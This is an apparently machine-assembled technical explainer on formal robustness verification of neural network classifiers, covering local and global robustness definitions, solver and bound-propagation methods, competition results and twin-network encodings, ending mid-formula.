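# Local and global robustness verification of deployed neural networks, and tracing failures to their data source

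## Background: networks, perturbations and what a verifier proves

Robustness verification means trying to prove that small changes to an input cannot change a neural network's answer. Such proofs matter because many networks that classify images accurately will switch to a different answer after a change too slight for a person to notice. Researchers call such an altered input an adversarial example. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang) shows a dashboard-camera photograph in which turning a single pixel green changes the classification from a red traffic light to a green one. Testing cannot rule such cases out, because even a tiny region around an image contains too many inputs to check one at a time, whereas a proof covers the whole region.

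Most existing tools prove robustness around one chosen input. Extending these proofs to whatever inputs a deployed network receives is a harder problem, which researchers call global robustness. When a proof fails, a separate problem is to find which training examples, or which supplier of examples, caused the flaw. Both problems build on the same few definitions.

### Scores, margins and where the weights come from

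In a feed-forward network, each unit takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant, and applies an activation function. The most important activation function in verification is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A unit is active when z is positive and inactive otherwise. Its output is linear in z in either state. Nearly every method described below therefore relies on the fact that, once the state of every ReLU is known, the whole network reduces to a single linear function of its input.

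A classifier with k classes ends in k numbers, its scores (many papers say logits), and its answer is the class with the highest score. Write f(x)ᵢ for the score of class i at input x, and c for the chosen class. The margin is the gap to the runner-up:

m(x) = f(x)_c − max f(x)ᵢ over all i ≠ c

Scores of 4.1, 3.8 and 0.2 give a margin of 0.3. Many classifiers then convert the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, and the probability of the chosen class is the softmax confidence. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so a proof that the class stays the same doesn't need to include it. In *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, however, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) use "confidence" for the raw score.

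A training algorithm adjusts a network's weights until its outputs fit a finite set of examples. Developers often assemble that set from several sources, such as public collections, labelling contractors and customers. The verifiers discussed here read the trained weights and need no access to the examples. A proof or a counterexample therefore describes the function that training produced, but does not show which examples, or which sources, influenced a given weight.

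### Local robustness

A property in this field has two parts, which Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, call the precondition and the postcondition. The precondition fixes a set of inputs, and the postcondition states what must be true of the output for each of them. In a local property, this set is a neighbourhood of one input, usually a test image.

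Local robustness at input x with perturbation radius ε is the property that

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, the network assigns x′ the same class as x.

The norm ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change in any single coordinate, so the neighbourhood is a box. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the box has 3,072 dimensions, and a radius of 2/255 lets each colour value change by up to two of its 255 brightness steps, independently of the others.

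Some authors, including Kwiatkowska and Zhang, instead compare the prediction for x′ with the true label, so a network that misclassifies x fails even without a perturbation. Under the definition above, such a network can still be robust at x, because robustness does not require accuracy. As Singh and colleagues point out, a network that predicts the same class for every input is perfectly robust but useless.

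Choosing ε requires judgement, because the mathematics does not determine it. An input far from any decision boundary should be robust within a large radius, while even a tiny radius may be acceptable for an input near one. Katz and colleagues count the need to choose a radius for each point among the main drawbacks of the definition, though they note that a binary search can find the largest radius for which a proof succeeds at a given point.

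The margin lets us state local robustness as a minimisation problem. With c fixed as the class the network chooses at x, the network is locally robust if the smallest value of f(x′)_c − f(x′)ᵢ, over all x′ in the box and all other classes i, is positive. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, call this value the worst-case logit difference. A verifier seldom needs to find it exactly, because any positive lower bound proves robustness.

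### The three answers

De Palma and colleagues define a verifier as a function that takes a robustness question and returns 1 if it has proved the property, −1 if it has found a counterexample (here, an input inside the box with a different class), and 0 if the answer is unknown. Tools often print "unsat" for a proof and "sat" for a counterexample because they search for a violation, and "unsatisfiable" means that none exists.

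A sound verifier never declares a false property proved, while a complete one proves every true property if given enough time. Soundness is harder to check from outside. Anyone can test a counterexample by running the network on it, floating-point effects aside, but no number of runs will confirm a proof. VNN-COMP, an annual competition between verification tools, penalises wrong answers heavily. Under the rules in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), a correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, an unknown earns nothing, and an incorrect result carries a 150-point penalty. The organisers rarely know the right answer beforehand. When tools disagree, the one claiming a violation must produce a counterexample that works, so an unsound proof can go undetected if no competitor finds the violation.

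Deciding robustness for feed-forward ReLU networks is NP-complete, so every known complete method can need time that grows exponentially with the number of units. Users therefore set a time limit, and a complete verifier that reaches it returns "unknown", as any other verifier would. De Palma and colleagues treat "unknown" results as normal in the field and criticise earlier work that assumed a definite answer to every question.

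### Constraint solving

A network small enough to work by hand shows how the main techniques differ. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, two hidden units and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y = h₁ + h₂

(The hidden layer is the same as the first layer of the running example in Kwiatkowska and Zhang.) The property to prove is that y is at most 2.5. This is close to a robustness question. Suppose y is the score of one class and a rival class has a constant score of 2.5. At the centre point (0.5, 0.5), y is 1, so the network predicts the rival class by a margin of 1.5. The box of radius 0.5 around that point is the whole input range, and the prediction is the same everywhere in the box if y stays strictly below 2.5.

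One way to decide whether the property holds is to encode the network, the input range and the negation of the property (y > 2.5) as constraints and pass them to a solver. Any solution is a counterexample. If the solver proves that none exists, the property holds. For a classifier, the negation is that some other class scores highest. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers accept constraints that mix logic and arithmetic in this way.

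The ReLUs make verification difficult. Each is linear once its state is fixed, so a solver can try both states of each unit and solve a linear problem for every combination, but n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations. Reluplex, the algorithm that Katz and colleagues apply to robustness, delays this splitting as long as it can. It sets the ReLU constraints aside, works on the linear part, and derives bounds that often show that a unit has only one possible state. In the small network, x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so h₁ always equals x₁ + x₂. Only h₂ has two possible states, which leaves two linear problems instead of four.

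The group used Reluplex to verify properties of 45 networks of 300 ReLUs each, built for a prototype of the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. In 2017, local robustness could be verified only for networks of up to about several hundred units, and verification was slow. One query checked whether any score could change by 0.03 or more within a radius of 0.018 of a single input. It took 38,161 seconds, more than ten hours, when run sequentially. The SMT approach is still in use. The current tool NeuralSAT adds a technique from logic solvers that records combinations of unit states that lead to a contradiction and skips them later.

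Mixed-integer programming expresses the same choice with numbers. Suppose the value z entering a ReLU is known to lie between l and u, with l negative and u positive. Introduce a variable s that may only be 0 or 1, and require of the unit's output a that

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u·s, a ≤ z − l·(1 − s)

With s = 1 these inequalities force a = z, the active state, and with s = 0 they force a = 0. An optimiser can then minimise the margin directly. It first lets s take fractional values, which makes the problem linear and easy to solve but also allows values of a that no ReLU would output. The closer l and u are to the true range of z, the fewer such values there are, so good bounds on the network's internal values help even an exact solver.

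### Bound propagation

Bound propagation computes such bounds layer by layer, without search. Its simplest form uses intervals. A weighted sum is smallest when every input with a positive weight takes its lowest value and every input with a negative weight takes its highest, and it is largest when these choices are reversed. A ReLU then replaces any negative bound with zero.

In the small network, x₁ + x₂ lies in [0, 2], so h₁ does too. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies in [−1, 1], so h₂ lies in [0, 1]. Adding these ranges gives [0, 3] for y, which does not prove the claim that y is at most 2.5, even though the claim is true. An output of 3 would require h₁ = 2, which happens only at x₁ = x₂ = 1, and h₂ = 1, which happens only at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. Interval arithmetic ignores the fact that both units depend on the same inputs. The result is an over-approximation, a range that contains every value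 the network can produce and some that it cannot, and the apparent violation is called a spurious counterexample.

This looseness builds up with depth. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) splits networks across two graphics processors and, to save communication, uses interval bounds for some inner units instead of tighter ones. In a handwritten-digit classifier with two layers of 256 units, this hardly changed the final bounds. With four layers it changed them by as much as 5.6, and with six layers by as much as 792. The bounds were sound at every depth, but with six layers they were too wide to prove anything.

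Tighter methods carry linear expressions in the original inputs through the network in place of plain numbers. The best known is CROWN. Where a ReLU's state is uncertain, CROWN encloses it between two straight lines, the upper one being

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

which is also the upper limit that the mixed-integer constraints give when s may be fractional. For h₂, with l = −1 and u = 1, the line is (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. Adding h₁ = x₁ + x₂ gives

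y ≤ 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5

whose largest value over the input range, at x₁ = x₂ = 1, is exactly 2.5. Linear bounds thus prove the stated property, though with nothing to spare. They do not prove the robustness version, which needs y strictly below 2.5, nor a tighter claim such as "at most 2.2". A refinement named α-CROWN tunes the slopes of the lower lines by gradient ascent, which often helps in larger networks but not here, since the upper line has no slope to tune. Other tools propagate geometric shapes such as zonotopes and star sets. Used without any splitting, approximations of this kind are sound and incomplete.

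### Branch and bound

A verifier can resolve an "unknown" by dividing the problem and computing bounds again on each part. De Palma and colleagues describe this as a loop over a list of unresolved subproblems, starting with only the original problem. The verifier takes a subproblem from the list and looks for a counterexample. If it finds one, it stops and returns it. If not, it computes a lower bound on the margin. A positive bound settles the subproblem. Otherwise, the verifier splits the subproblem into two smaller ones and adds them to the list. When the list is empty, the verifier has proved the property.

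In the small network the natural split is on the sign of x₁ − x₂. Where x₁ ≥ x₂, the second unit is active and h₂ = x₁ − x₂, so the output is (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, which lies between 0 and 2. Where x₁ ≤ x₂, the second unit outputs zero and y = x₁ + x₂, which also lies between 0 and 2. The true range is therefore [0, 2], which proves both "at most 2.5" and "at most 2.2" and guarantees the rival class a margin of at least 0.5 over the whole box. The proof needs the linear expressions as well as the split, because they let x₂ cancel where x₁ ≥ x₂. Plain intervals on that side would still give upper bounds of 2 for h₁ and 1 for h₂, and so 3 for the sum.

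A verifier can split either the input box or the states of the ReLUs. Splitting the box suits networks with few inputs, such as the ACAS Xu networks, which have five. For images, with thousands of inputs, splitting on ReLUs usually works better. Once every uncertain ReLU in a subproblem has a fixed state, the network is linear there and the subproblem can be solved exactly, so the method can be complete. In the worst case, however, the number of subproblems grows exponentially with the number of uncertain ReLUs. β-CROWN builds the ReLU splits into the bound computation, so a graphics processor can evaluate thousands of subproblems together without solving a linear program for each.

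The results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) give an idea of how much branching adds. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry, searches for counterexamples by gradient descent, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops if they fail. On the ACAS Xu properties, it proved 54, while five tools that also branch proved 139.

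### How large a network can verifiers handle?

VNN-COMP grew from seven ranked tools in 2025 to thirteen in 2026. α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound on a graphics processor, won both years. In 2026 it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. Vibecheck, a verifier its makers built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, finished close behind. The table gives the best result on five problem sets, excluding one disputable score on the vision transformers.

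| Problem set | Network | Parameters | Solved | Proved | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | collision avoidance, 5 inputs | 13,000 | 186 of 186 | 139 | 47 |
| CIFAR-100 | residual image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 | 127 | 33 |
| TinyImageNet | residual image classifier | 3.6 million | 178 of 200 | 139 | 39 |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 | 18 | 0 |
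| ViT | small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 | 123 | 0 |

Progress is easiest to see on ACAS Xu because the properties have stayed the same. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

The other rows show that parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. Verifiers resolved every problem on VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, but left more than a third open on transformers about two thousand times smaller. The VGG-16 set has only 18 problems, ranging from changing one pixel to changing all of them, so it is limited evidence about that network under broad perturbations. Transformers contain operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU. Difficulty also depends considerably on the number of ReLUs whose state remains uncertain. One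 problem set in the competition rewrites existing networks to compute the same function with more uncertain ReLUs, which makes the same properties harder to prove.

The percentages also depend on how the proposers selected their problems. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, they removed images that basic CROWN could already verify, so 80 or 89 per cent is the success rate on the harder images that remained. For the vision transformers, they removed the easy proofs and also the images for which an attack had found a counterexample. One tool, ACT, claimed proofs for all 200 of the remaining problems. Ladner and colleagues include the proposers' warning that an unsound claim would be difficult to expose with hardly any known violations left in the set, so the 123 proofs by α,β-CROWN are the safer figure.

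Six image classifiers trained to be robust and easy to verify give a better picture of ordinary performance. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 (about 5 per cent) ended without an answer, and for the worst network the share was 14.33 per cent. One of the networks, trained for a radius of 2/255 on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, classified 83.54 per cent of the images correctly, and the verifier certified 66.04 per cent as both correct and robust. For a network of the same design trained for a radius of 8/255, the figures were 57.19 and 35.49 per cent. So even with favourable training, a larger radius lowers both accuracy and the share of images certified, and time limits explain only a small part of the gap between the two.

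Memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that the weights of one layer with 262,144 units and 4,096 inputs take up about 4 gigabytes, before the verifier stores any bounds. In their branch-and-bound runs, the tunable slopes of α-CROWN took up more memory than the weights did. The competition's networks for language are much smaller. Its sentence-classification problems use one with about 4,000 parameters, which takes a 30-dimensional summary of each sentence as input. The proof does not cover the far larger language model that computes the summary.

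## Why proofs around single inputs do not cover all inputs, and what a global property can say

A score such as "90 per cent of test inputs certified" is the share of inputs in a chosen set for which a verifier proved local robustness at a stated radius. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) points out that if the verifier is incomplete, the share that is actually robust may be higher. Each proof covers only the box of radius ε around its input, which most papers call an ε-ball.

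If the test set is a random sample of the inputs that the network will later receive, the score also estimates the share of those inputs that would pass the same check. With 10,000 test inputs and 90 per cent certified, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that share runs from about 89.4 to 90.6 per cent. The estimate does not show which inputs would fail, and it stops being valid if the conditions of use change or an attacker picks the inputs. It also applies to only one set of weights. Retraining the same design from a different random seed can change the score a great deal, which is the subject of *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026).

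### How much of the input space do the boxes cover?

The images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. A box of radius 0.1 is 0.2 wide in every pixel, so five boxes side by side span the range of one pixel. A grid of boxes that covers the whole image space therefore needs

5⁷⁸⁴ ≈ 10⁵⁴⁸

of them. No other arrangement needs fewer, because one box takes up at most 0.2⁷⁸⁴ of the volume. Certifying 10,000 test images at this radius covers at most one part in 10⁵⁴⁴ of the space. The dimension is what makes the number so large. For the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network, the same grid has only 3,125 boxes.

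Nearly all of those 10⁵⁴⁸ boxes contain visual noise that no user would submit, so the count exaggerates the practical gap. But the boxes around real images do not reach other real images either. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, found that the closest two images in the MNIST test set were 0.33 apart, so a box of radius 0.1 around one test image never contains another. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, found that the verified regions around known data points were too small to contain test inputs. They propose describing a region by the network's activation pattern (which of its units are active) instead of by distance from an example. Their patterns cover 84 per cent of the MNIST data.

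A developer could instead verify each input as it arrives. If the network gives a single answer throughout the box around the received input, and an attacker altered the original by no more than ε, then the original lies in that box and gets the same answer. *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (2020) explores this idea and reports that correctly classified inputs had much larger robust radii than misclassified or attacked ones. A system could therefore reject inputs whose radius is small. However, each call to the verifier took 11 seconds on average for a network of only 100 units.

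### How certifiable radii vary between inputs

A score at one radius also does not show how close each input came to passing or failing. Bosman, Berger and colleagues, in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, therefore estimated the largest certifiable radius of each input separately. They tested twelve fully connected MNIST classifiers on the first 100 training and first 100 test images, excluding the images each network misclassified. For each remaining image, they searched 200 radii from 0.001 to 0.399 with a variant of binary search that runs two verification queries at once. Each image took about three and a half hours of processor time on average. Time-outs and memory errors made the result less precise for 61 of the 2,301 image-network pairs.

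Which of two networks looked more robust depended on the radius. At 0.012, one network was robust on all of its training images and another on 93 per cent. At 0.04, the first fell to 49 per cent and the second only to 66 per cent. An image's robust radius in one network also only weakly predicted its radius in another, with an average rank correlation between networks of 0.39 on test images.

Bosman and colleagues found no significant difference between the radii of training and test images. For 11 of the 12 networks, the radii were also consistent with a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. They suggest that one could use such a distribution to draw conclusions about unseen images from the same source without verifying them. The evidence for this is fairly weak. With 100 images in each sample, the statistical test detects a difference only if the two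 cumulative curves are about 19 percentage points apart somewhere. On harder data, the radii themselves were uncertain. For a fully connected CIFAR-10 network, the verifier resolved none of its queries for 30 to 62 per cent of the test images, depending on how the network was trained.

Even a perfect fit would not be a guarantee. A log-normal distribution gives some probability to every interval above zero, however small, so it implies that a few unseen images will fail at any radius a developer chooses.

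### Verifying similar inputs together

Separate proofs take so long that it would help to verify inputs in groups, as Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen's complete verifier, BaVerLy, does. It groups images of the same class that activate similar sets of units. It analyses the box around each image separately through the early layers, then joins the analyses at an intermediate layer, where the network's representations of the images have become more alike. If the joint proof succeeds, every box in the group is robust. If it fails, the solver identifies one suspect box, which BaVerLy checks separately before continuing with the others.

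On sets of 100 images from one class, BaVerLy was on average 2.3 times as fast as checking the boxes one by one. In the best case, it cut the time from 23.6 hours to 5.8 hours. On the first 100 MNIST test images, which include all ten digits, it cut the time for one convolutional network from 32 hours to 12 hours, and 98 of the images proved robust at radius 0.03.

Joining the boxes at the input instead worked badly. In one experiment, a variant that enclosed each group of images in one large box proved at most two images robust in ten hours, while BaVerLy took under an hour and a half to reach a result for all 98 correctly classified images. The images are so far apart that the large box also contains many inputs outside the original boxes, and some of these produce spurious counterexamples.

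An older technique, shared certificates, prepares reusable proofs from training images. The verifier can skip the rest of a later image's analysis if the image's bounds at some layer fall inside a region already proved safe. This helps with unseen images, but the verifier still has to run the first layers of the analysis for each one, and existing versions of the technique are incomplete. On one network, the approximation behind shared certificates proved 56 of 88 images robust, while BaVerLy proved 69.

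A twofold or fourfold speed-up still leaves a count like 10⁵⁴⁸ far too large to check, and Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen state that their method gives no guarantee for boxes outside the set. One of their observations suggests that a broader guarantee could use margins. In the digit class they examined, the images that needed separate analysis had smaller margins than those proved within a group, and at least half of the separately analyzed images were not robust.

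### Why no useful classifier is robust everywhere

The obvious way to make local robustness global is to require it at every point:

for all x and x′ in the input domain with ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ ε, the network assigns x and x′ the same class.

No classifier that uses at least two classes can satisfy this property on a connected domain. Suppose first that the domain is a box, as it is for images, and let a and b be two inputs in different classes. Their midpoint cannot share a class with both, so at least one half of the line from a to b also has endpoints in different classes. If we keep that half and repeat, then after n steps the endpoints are ‖a − b‖∞ / 2ⁿ apart and still in different classes. Once n is large enough, this distance is smaller than ε and the pair violates the property. For pixels between 0 and 1, the endpoints are at most 1/128 apart after seven steps.

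The argument does not depend on how the network works or how well it was trained. It extends to any connected domain, because a chain of points with steps no longer than ε links any two inputs of different classes, and the class has to change at some step. Possible digital images are separate points, since a pixel usually has only 256 brightness levels. But steps of 1/255 link all of them, so the property still fails for every ε of at least 1/255.

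The result also means that the grid of 10⁵⁴⁸ proofs would fail even if a developer had the time for it. Neighbouring boxes share a face, so if the class were constant within each box, it would be constant over the whole space.

This problem does not arise in domains with gaps wider than ε. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier fairness verifiers that divide the input space by categorical features, such as a yes-or-no answer on a form, and compare only inputs in the same division. The class may then change only between divisions. Pixels and most sensor readings have no such gaps, so a global property for them has to relax the requirement near decision boundaries.

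### Why a violation takes two runs

In local robustness, x is fixed and its class is already known, so one run of the network on x′ shows whether x′ is a counterexample. In a global property, neither input is fixed. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) explains that only the two inputs together form a counterexample.

A single run of a network can never rule out global robustness, however the property is reformulated. A network that returns the same scores for every input is globally robust under every definition below, and for any input and any set of scores, there is one such network that produces those scores on that input.

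A single run can violate a safety property, but it takes a pair of runs to violate a two-safety property. Two-safety properties are hyperproperties, which relate several runs of the same system. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) calls them relational specifications. Examples include monotonicity (raising one input never raises a given output) and a form of fairness for which Boetius and Leue compare one run for each value of a sensitive attribute. To check a two-safety property, a verifier typically analyzes two copies of the network together.

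A counterexample to a global property also carries less information than a counterexample to a local one. It shows that two nearby inputs get different answers, but not which answer is wrong.

### Limiting how far the scores can move

One way to relax the requirement is to let the class change but forbid sudden jumps in the scores. Katz and colleagues proposed this in 2017. With ε for the input radius and δ for the permitted change in a score (they use the letters the other way round), the property is that

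for all x and x′ in the input domain with ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ ε, |f(x)ᵢ − f(x′)ᵢ| < δ for every class i.

A Lipschitz constant K for the scores leads to a similar bound, since no score can then move by more than Kε.

When the property holds, every score moves by less than δ. The chosen class's score can fall and a rival's can rise, but the gap between them shrinks by less than 2δ, so any input with a margin of at least 2δ keeps its class. The reverse does not hold, because a network can keep the same class while its scores change by far more than δ.

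Users have to choose δ, and the result can depend on their choice. When Katz and colleagues tested a local version of the property at five points of an ACAS Xu network, three passed with δ = 0.01, four with 0.02 and all five with 0.03.

A network with one input x between 0 and 1 and two classes, A and B, makes the definitions easier to compare. Its score for A minus its score for B is 4x − 2, so it chooses A when x is above 0.5 and B when x is below 0.5, and its margin is |4x − 2|. If x changes by at most ε = 0.05, the difference between the scores changes by at most 4 × 0.05 = 0.2.

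How much each score changes depends on how the network produces the gap. If the scores are 4x − 2 and 0, the first changes by up to 0.2. If they are 2x − 1 and 1 − 2x, each changes by up to 0.1. Adding 100x to both scores in the first version raises the largest change to 5.2. All three networks give the same answers and softmax probabilities, but each requires a different value of δ.

The definition is therefore too strict in some cases and too lenient in others for someone who cares about the predicted class. A rise in the winning score from 10 to 20 can count as a violation even though it doesn't threaten the classification, while a change of class between two inputs with nearly equal scores is allowed. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, reject the definition for classifiers because it does not capture whether the classification changes.

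### Requiring robustness only where the margin is large

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen instead keep the requirement that the class must not change, and apply it only to inputs that lie far enough from a boundary as measured by the margin. For a class c and a threshold δ > 0, their property is that

for every x that the network assigns to c with margin m(x) ≥ δ, and every x′ with ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ ε, the network also assigns x′ to c.

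Raising δ exempts more inputs and makes the property easier to satisfy, so the most informative value is the smallest δ for which the property holds. The counterpart for a single input is the largest certifiable radius. The definition also works for other changes to an image, such as a shift in brightness or a black square over the centre. In a variant of the property, the designer names a class that the answer must not change to. For example, perturbing an image of a dog may change the network's answer to "cat", but not to "truck".

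In the example, an input of class A can change class only by moving as far as x = 0.5. With ε = 0.05, only class A inputs at 0.55 or below can move that far, and the margin at 0.55 is 0.2. By symmetry, the same is true of class B at 0.45. The threshold is therefore 0.2, since every input with a larger margin is safe and inputs with margins just below it are not. (Whether an input with a margin of exactly 0.2 is safe depends on how the network resolves the tie at x = 0.5.) If inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the guarantee covers 90 per cent of them, all except those between 0.45 and 0.55.

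This 90 per cent is more useful than the 90 per cent in a certified score because a user can tell which inputs it includes. Once a verifier has proved the property, the user can find a new input's margin with one ordinary run of the network. If the margin reaches the threshold, no perturbation within ε can change the answer, so the input needs no further verification.

The property does not constrain the network below the threshold, and a user may well need a dependable answer on those borderline inputs. As with local robustness, a network that is confidently wrong can still pass. But the property may also be stricter than a user wants, because it applies to meaningless inputs as well as real ones. A patch of noise that the network classifies with a large margin can raise the threshold for every real image. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen accept this because excluding meaningless inputs would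 require a formal description of the meaningful ones, which generally does not exist.

The 2024 paper by Athavale and colleagues uses the same one-sided form but measures certainty by softmax confidence. With two classes, a margin m corresponds to a softmax confidence of 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), so the threshold of 0.2 in the example becomes about 55 per cent. With more classes there is no fixed conversion, so a proof for one kind of threshold does not translate directly into a proof for the other. Among ten classes, a margin of 2 can correspond to a confidence anywhere between about 45 and 88 per cent, depending on the scores of the other eight.

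### Requiring confidence in both answers

The one-sided property can fail for networks that seem secure in practice, according to Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*. They give the example of a network that classifies a picture as a dog with 95 per cent confidence and, after a change to a few pixels, as a cat with 60 per cent. If the system discards every answer below 80 per cent, nobody will act on the mistaken "cat". Their symmetric version therefore counts a pair as a violation only if both answers are confident:

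for all x and x′ in the input domain with ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ ε, if the softmax confidence exceeds τ at both x and x′, the network assigns them the same class.

In the example, the most confident pair of conflicting answers is evenly spaced around the boundary, at 0.475 and 0.525, where both margins are 0.1. The symmetric version therefore needs a margin threshold of 0.1 (about 52.5 per cent softmax confidence), half the margin that the one-sided version needs. A network that satisfies the one-sided version at some threshold also satisfies the symmetric version at that threshold and any higher one. The converse is false, because at a margin threshold of 0.15 this network satisfies the symmetric version but not the one-sided version.

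The symmetric version suits a system that withholds or reviews its uncertain answers. In a system that acts on every answer, the weak "cat" would still cause harm. Two risks remain even with a cut-off. An attacker can push a confident, correct answer below the cut-off, so that the system stops answering. An attacker can also turn an answer the system would withhold into a different one it would accept. Suppose the unaltered picture is classified as a dog at 60 per cent, which the system would withhold, and the altered one as a cat at 95 per cent, which it would accept. The symmetric property permits this because one of the two answers is uncertain, but the one-sided property rules it out. Similarly, in the small network with a cut-off at a margin of 0.15, moving x from 0.49 to 0.54 turns a withheld "B" with a margin of 0.04 into an accepted "A" with a margin of 0.16.

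Either version can also hold without protecting any input. The margin in the example never exceeds 2, which corresponds to a softmax confidence of 88 per cent. At a threshold of 90 per cent, the network therefore satisfies both versions because its confidence is too low on every input. Dividing all of a classifier's scores by 1,000 can produce the same result at lower thresholds without changing any of its answers. A margin threshold on its own is no easier to interpret, since the same division shrinks the smallest valid δ from 0.2 to 0.0002. To judge a proof's value, a user also needs to know what share of inputs in practice meets the threshold.

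## Checking every pair of inputs with two copies of the network

A violation of a global property involves two runs of the network, so the usual approach is to encode the network twice in the solver's problem, once for each input. Katz and colleagues used this two-copy encoding with Reluplex in 2017, and all the methods below start from it. Other authors call it a twin-network encoding, a product network or self-composition.

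### From a global property to a solver query

Suppose the property is that no score changes by δ or more when the input changes by at most ε. The query has four parts:

1. Variables for two inputs, x and x′, each free to take any value in the input domain.
2. The constraints −ε ≤ x′ₖ − xₖ ≤ ε for every coordinate k, which keep the inputs close together.
3. Two copies of every layer, with the same weights but separate variables for the values of the units.
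4. The negation of the property, which is that some score differs by at least δ between the copies.

Any solution is a pair of inputs that violates the property, and if there are no solutions, the property holds, as in a local query. Only the fourth part depends on the property. For example, with a margin threshold, this part requires x to have a margin of at least δ and x′ to belong to a different class.

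The small network from the background section shows what the solver has to do. It has inputs between 0 and 1, hidden units h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and output y = h₁ + h₂. Take ε = 0.1 and ask whether y can change by 0.25. The input to h₁ is never negative, so only h₂ needs a binary variable s (1 for active, 0 for inactive). Its input z = x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, and the mixed-integer constraints become

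h₂ ≥ 0, h₂ ≥ z, h₂ ≤ s, h₂ ≤ z + 1 − s

The second copy has the same constraints on its own variables z′, h₂′ and s′.

The unit can be active or inactive in each copy, so the solver has four cases to check instead of the two for a single copy. If the unit is active in both copies, y equals 2x₁ in each, so a move of 0.1 changes y by at most 0.2. If it is inactive in both, y equals x₁ + x₂, and the limit is also 0.2. The same limit applies in the two mixed cases, where the inputs lie on opposite sides of the line x₁ = x₂. The change stays below 0.25 in all four cases, so the property holds.

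With n uncertain ReLUs, one copy of the network has up to 2ⁿ combinations of ReLU states, and two copies have up to the square of that, 2²ⁿ. For 20 units, the maximum rises from about a million combinations to about a trillion.

A global query is also harder because it covers the whole domain. In a local query, the inputs are limited to a small box, so many ReLUs can be identified in advance as always active or always inactive. For example, within 0.1 of the point (0.9, 0.1), x₁ − x₂ is at least 0.6, so h₂ is always active. Over the whole domain, h₂ can be active or inactive. A global query therefore has more ReLUs whose state isn't known in advance, in addition to having twice as many ReLUs in total. In 2017, Reluplex could handle several hundred units in local queries but only a few dozen in global ones, and Katz and colleagues recommended concentrating on local properties for the time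 being.

They also suggested dividing the input domain among several machines. If x and x′ must both lie in the same part, no machine checks the pairs whose inputs lie in different parts. Letting x′ range over the part enlarged by ε on every side ensures that these pairs are checked too.

### Linking the copies unit by unit

The query above connects the copies only at their inputs and outputs. That is enough for an exact solver, but a verifier that replaces ReLUs with linear bounds to save time can overestimate how much the output changes. Suppose s and s′ may take fractional values in the small network. Wherever x₁ = x₂, the relaxed h₂ can then be anything from 0 to 0.5. Because h₂ can be 0 in one copy and 0.5 in the other, the linear program gives 2ε + 0.5 as the maximum change in y, while the true maximum is 2ε. Even at ε = 0, when the two inputs are identical, this bound allows the outputs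 to differ by up to 0.5.

The remedy proposed by Wang, Huang and Zhu (2022), in *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*, is to track the difference between the copies at every hidden unit. Their interleaved encoding adds one variable for the difference before the ReLU, Δz = z′ − z, and one for the difference after it, Δa = a′ − a. A ReLU never enlarges a difference or reverses its sign, so Δa always lies between 0 and Δz. If Δz lies between l ≤ 0 and u ≥ 0, with l and u not both zero, it follows that

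l(u − Δz)/(u − l) ≤ Δa ≤ u(Δz − l)/(u − l)

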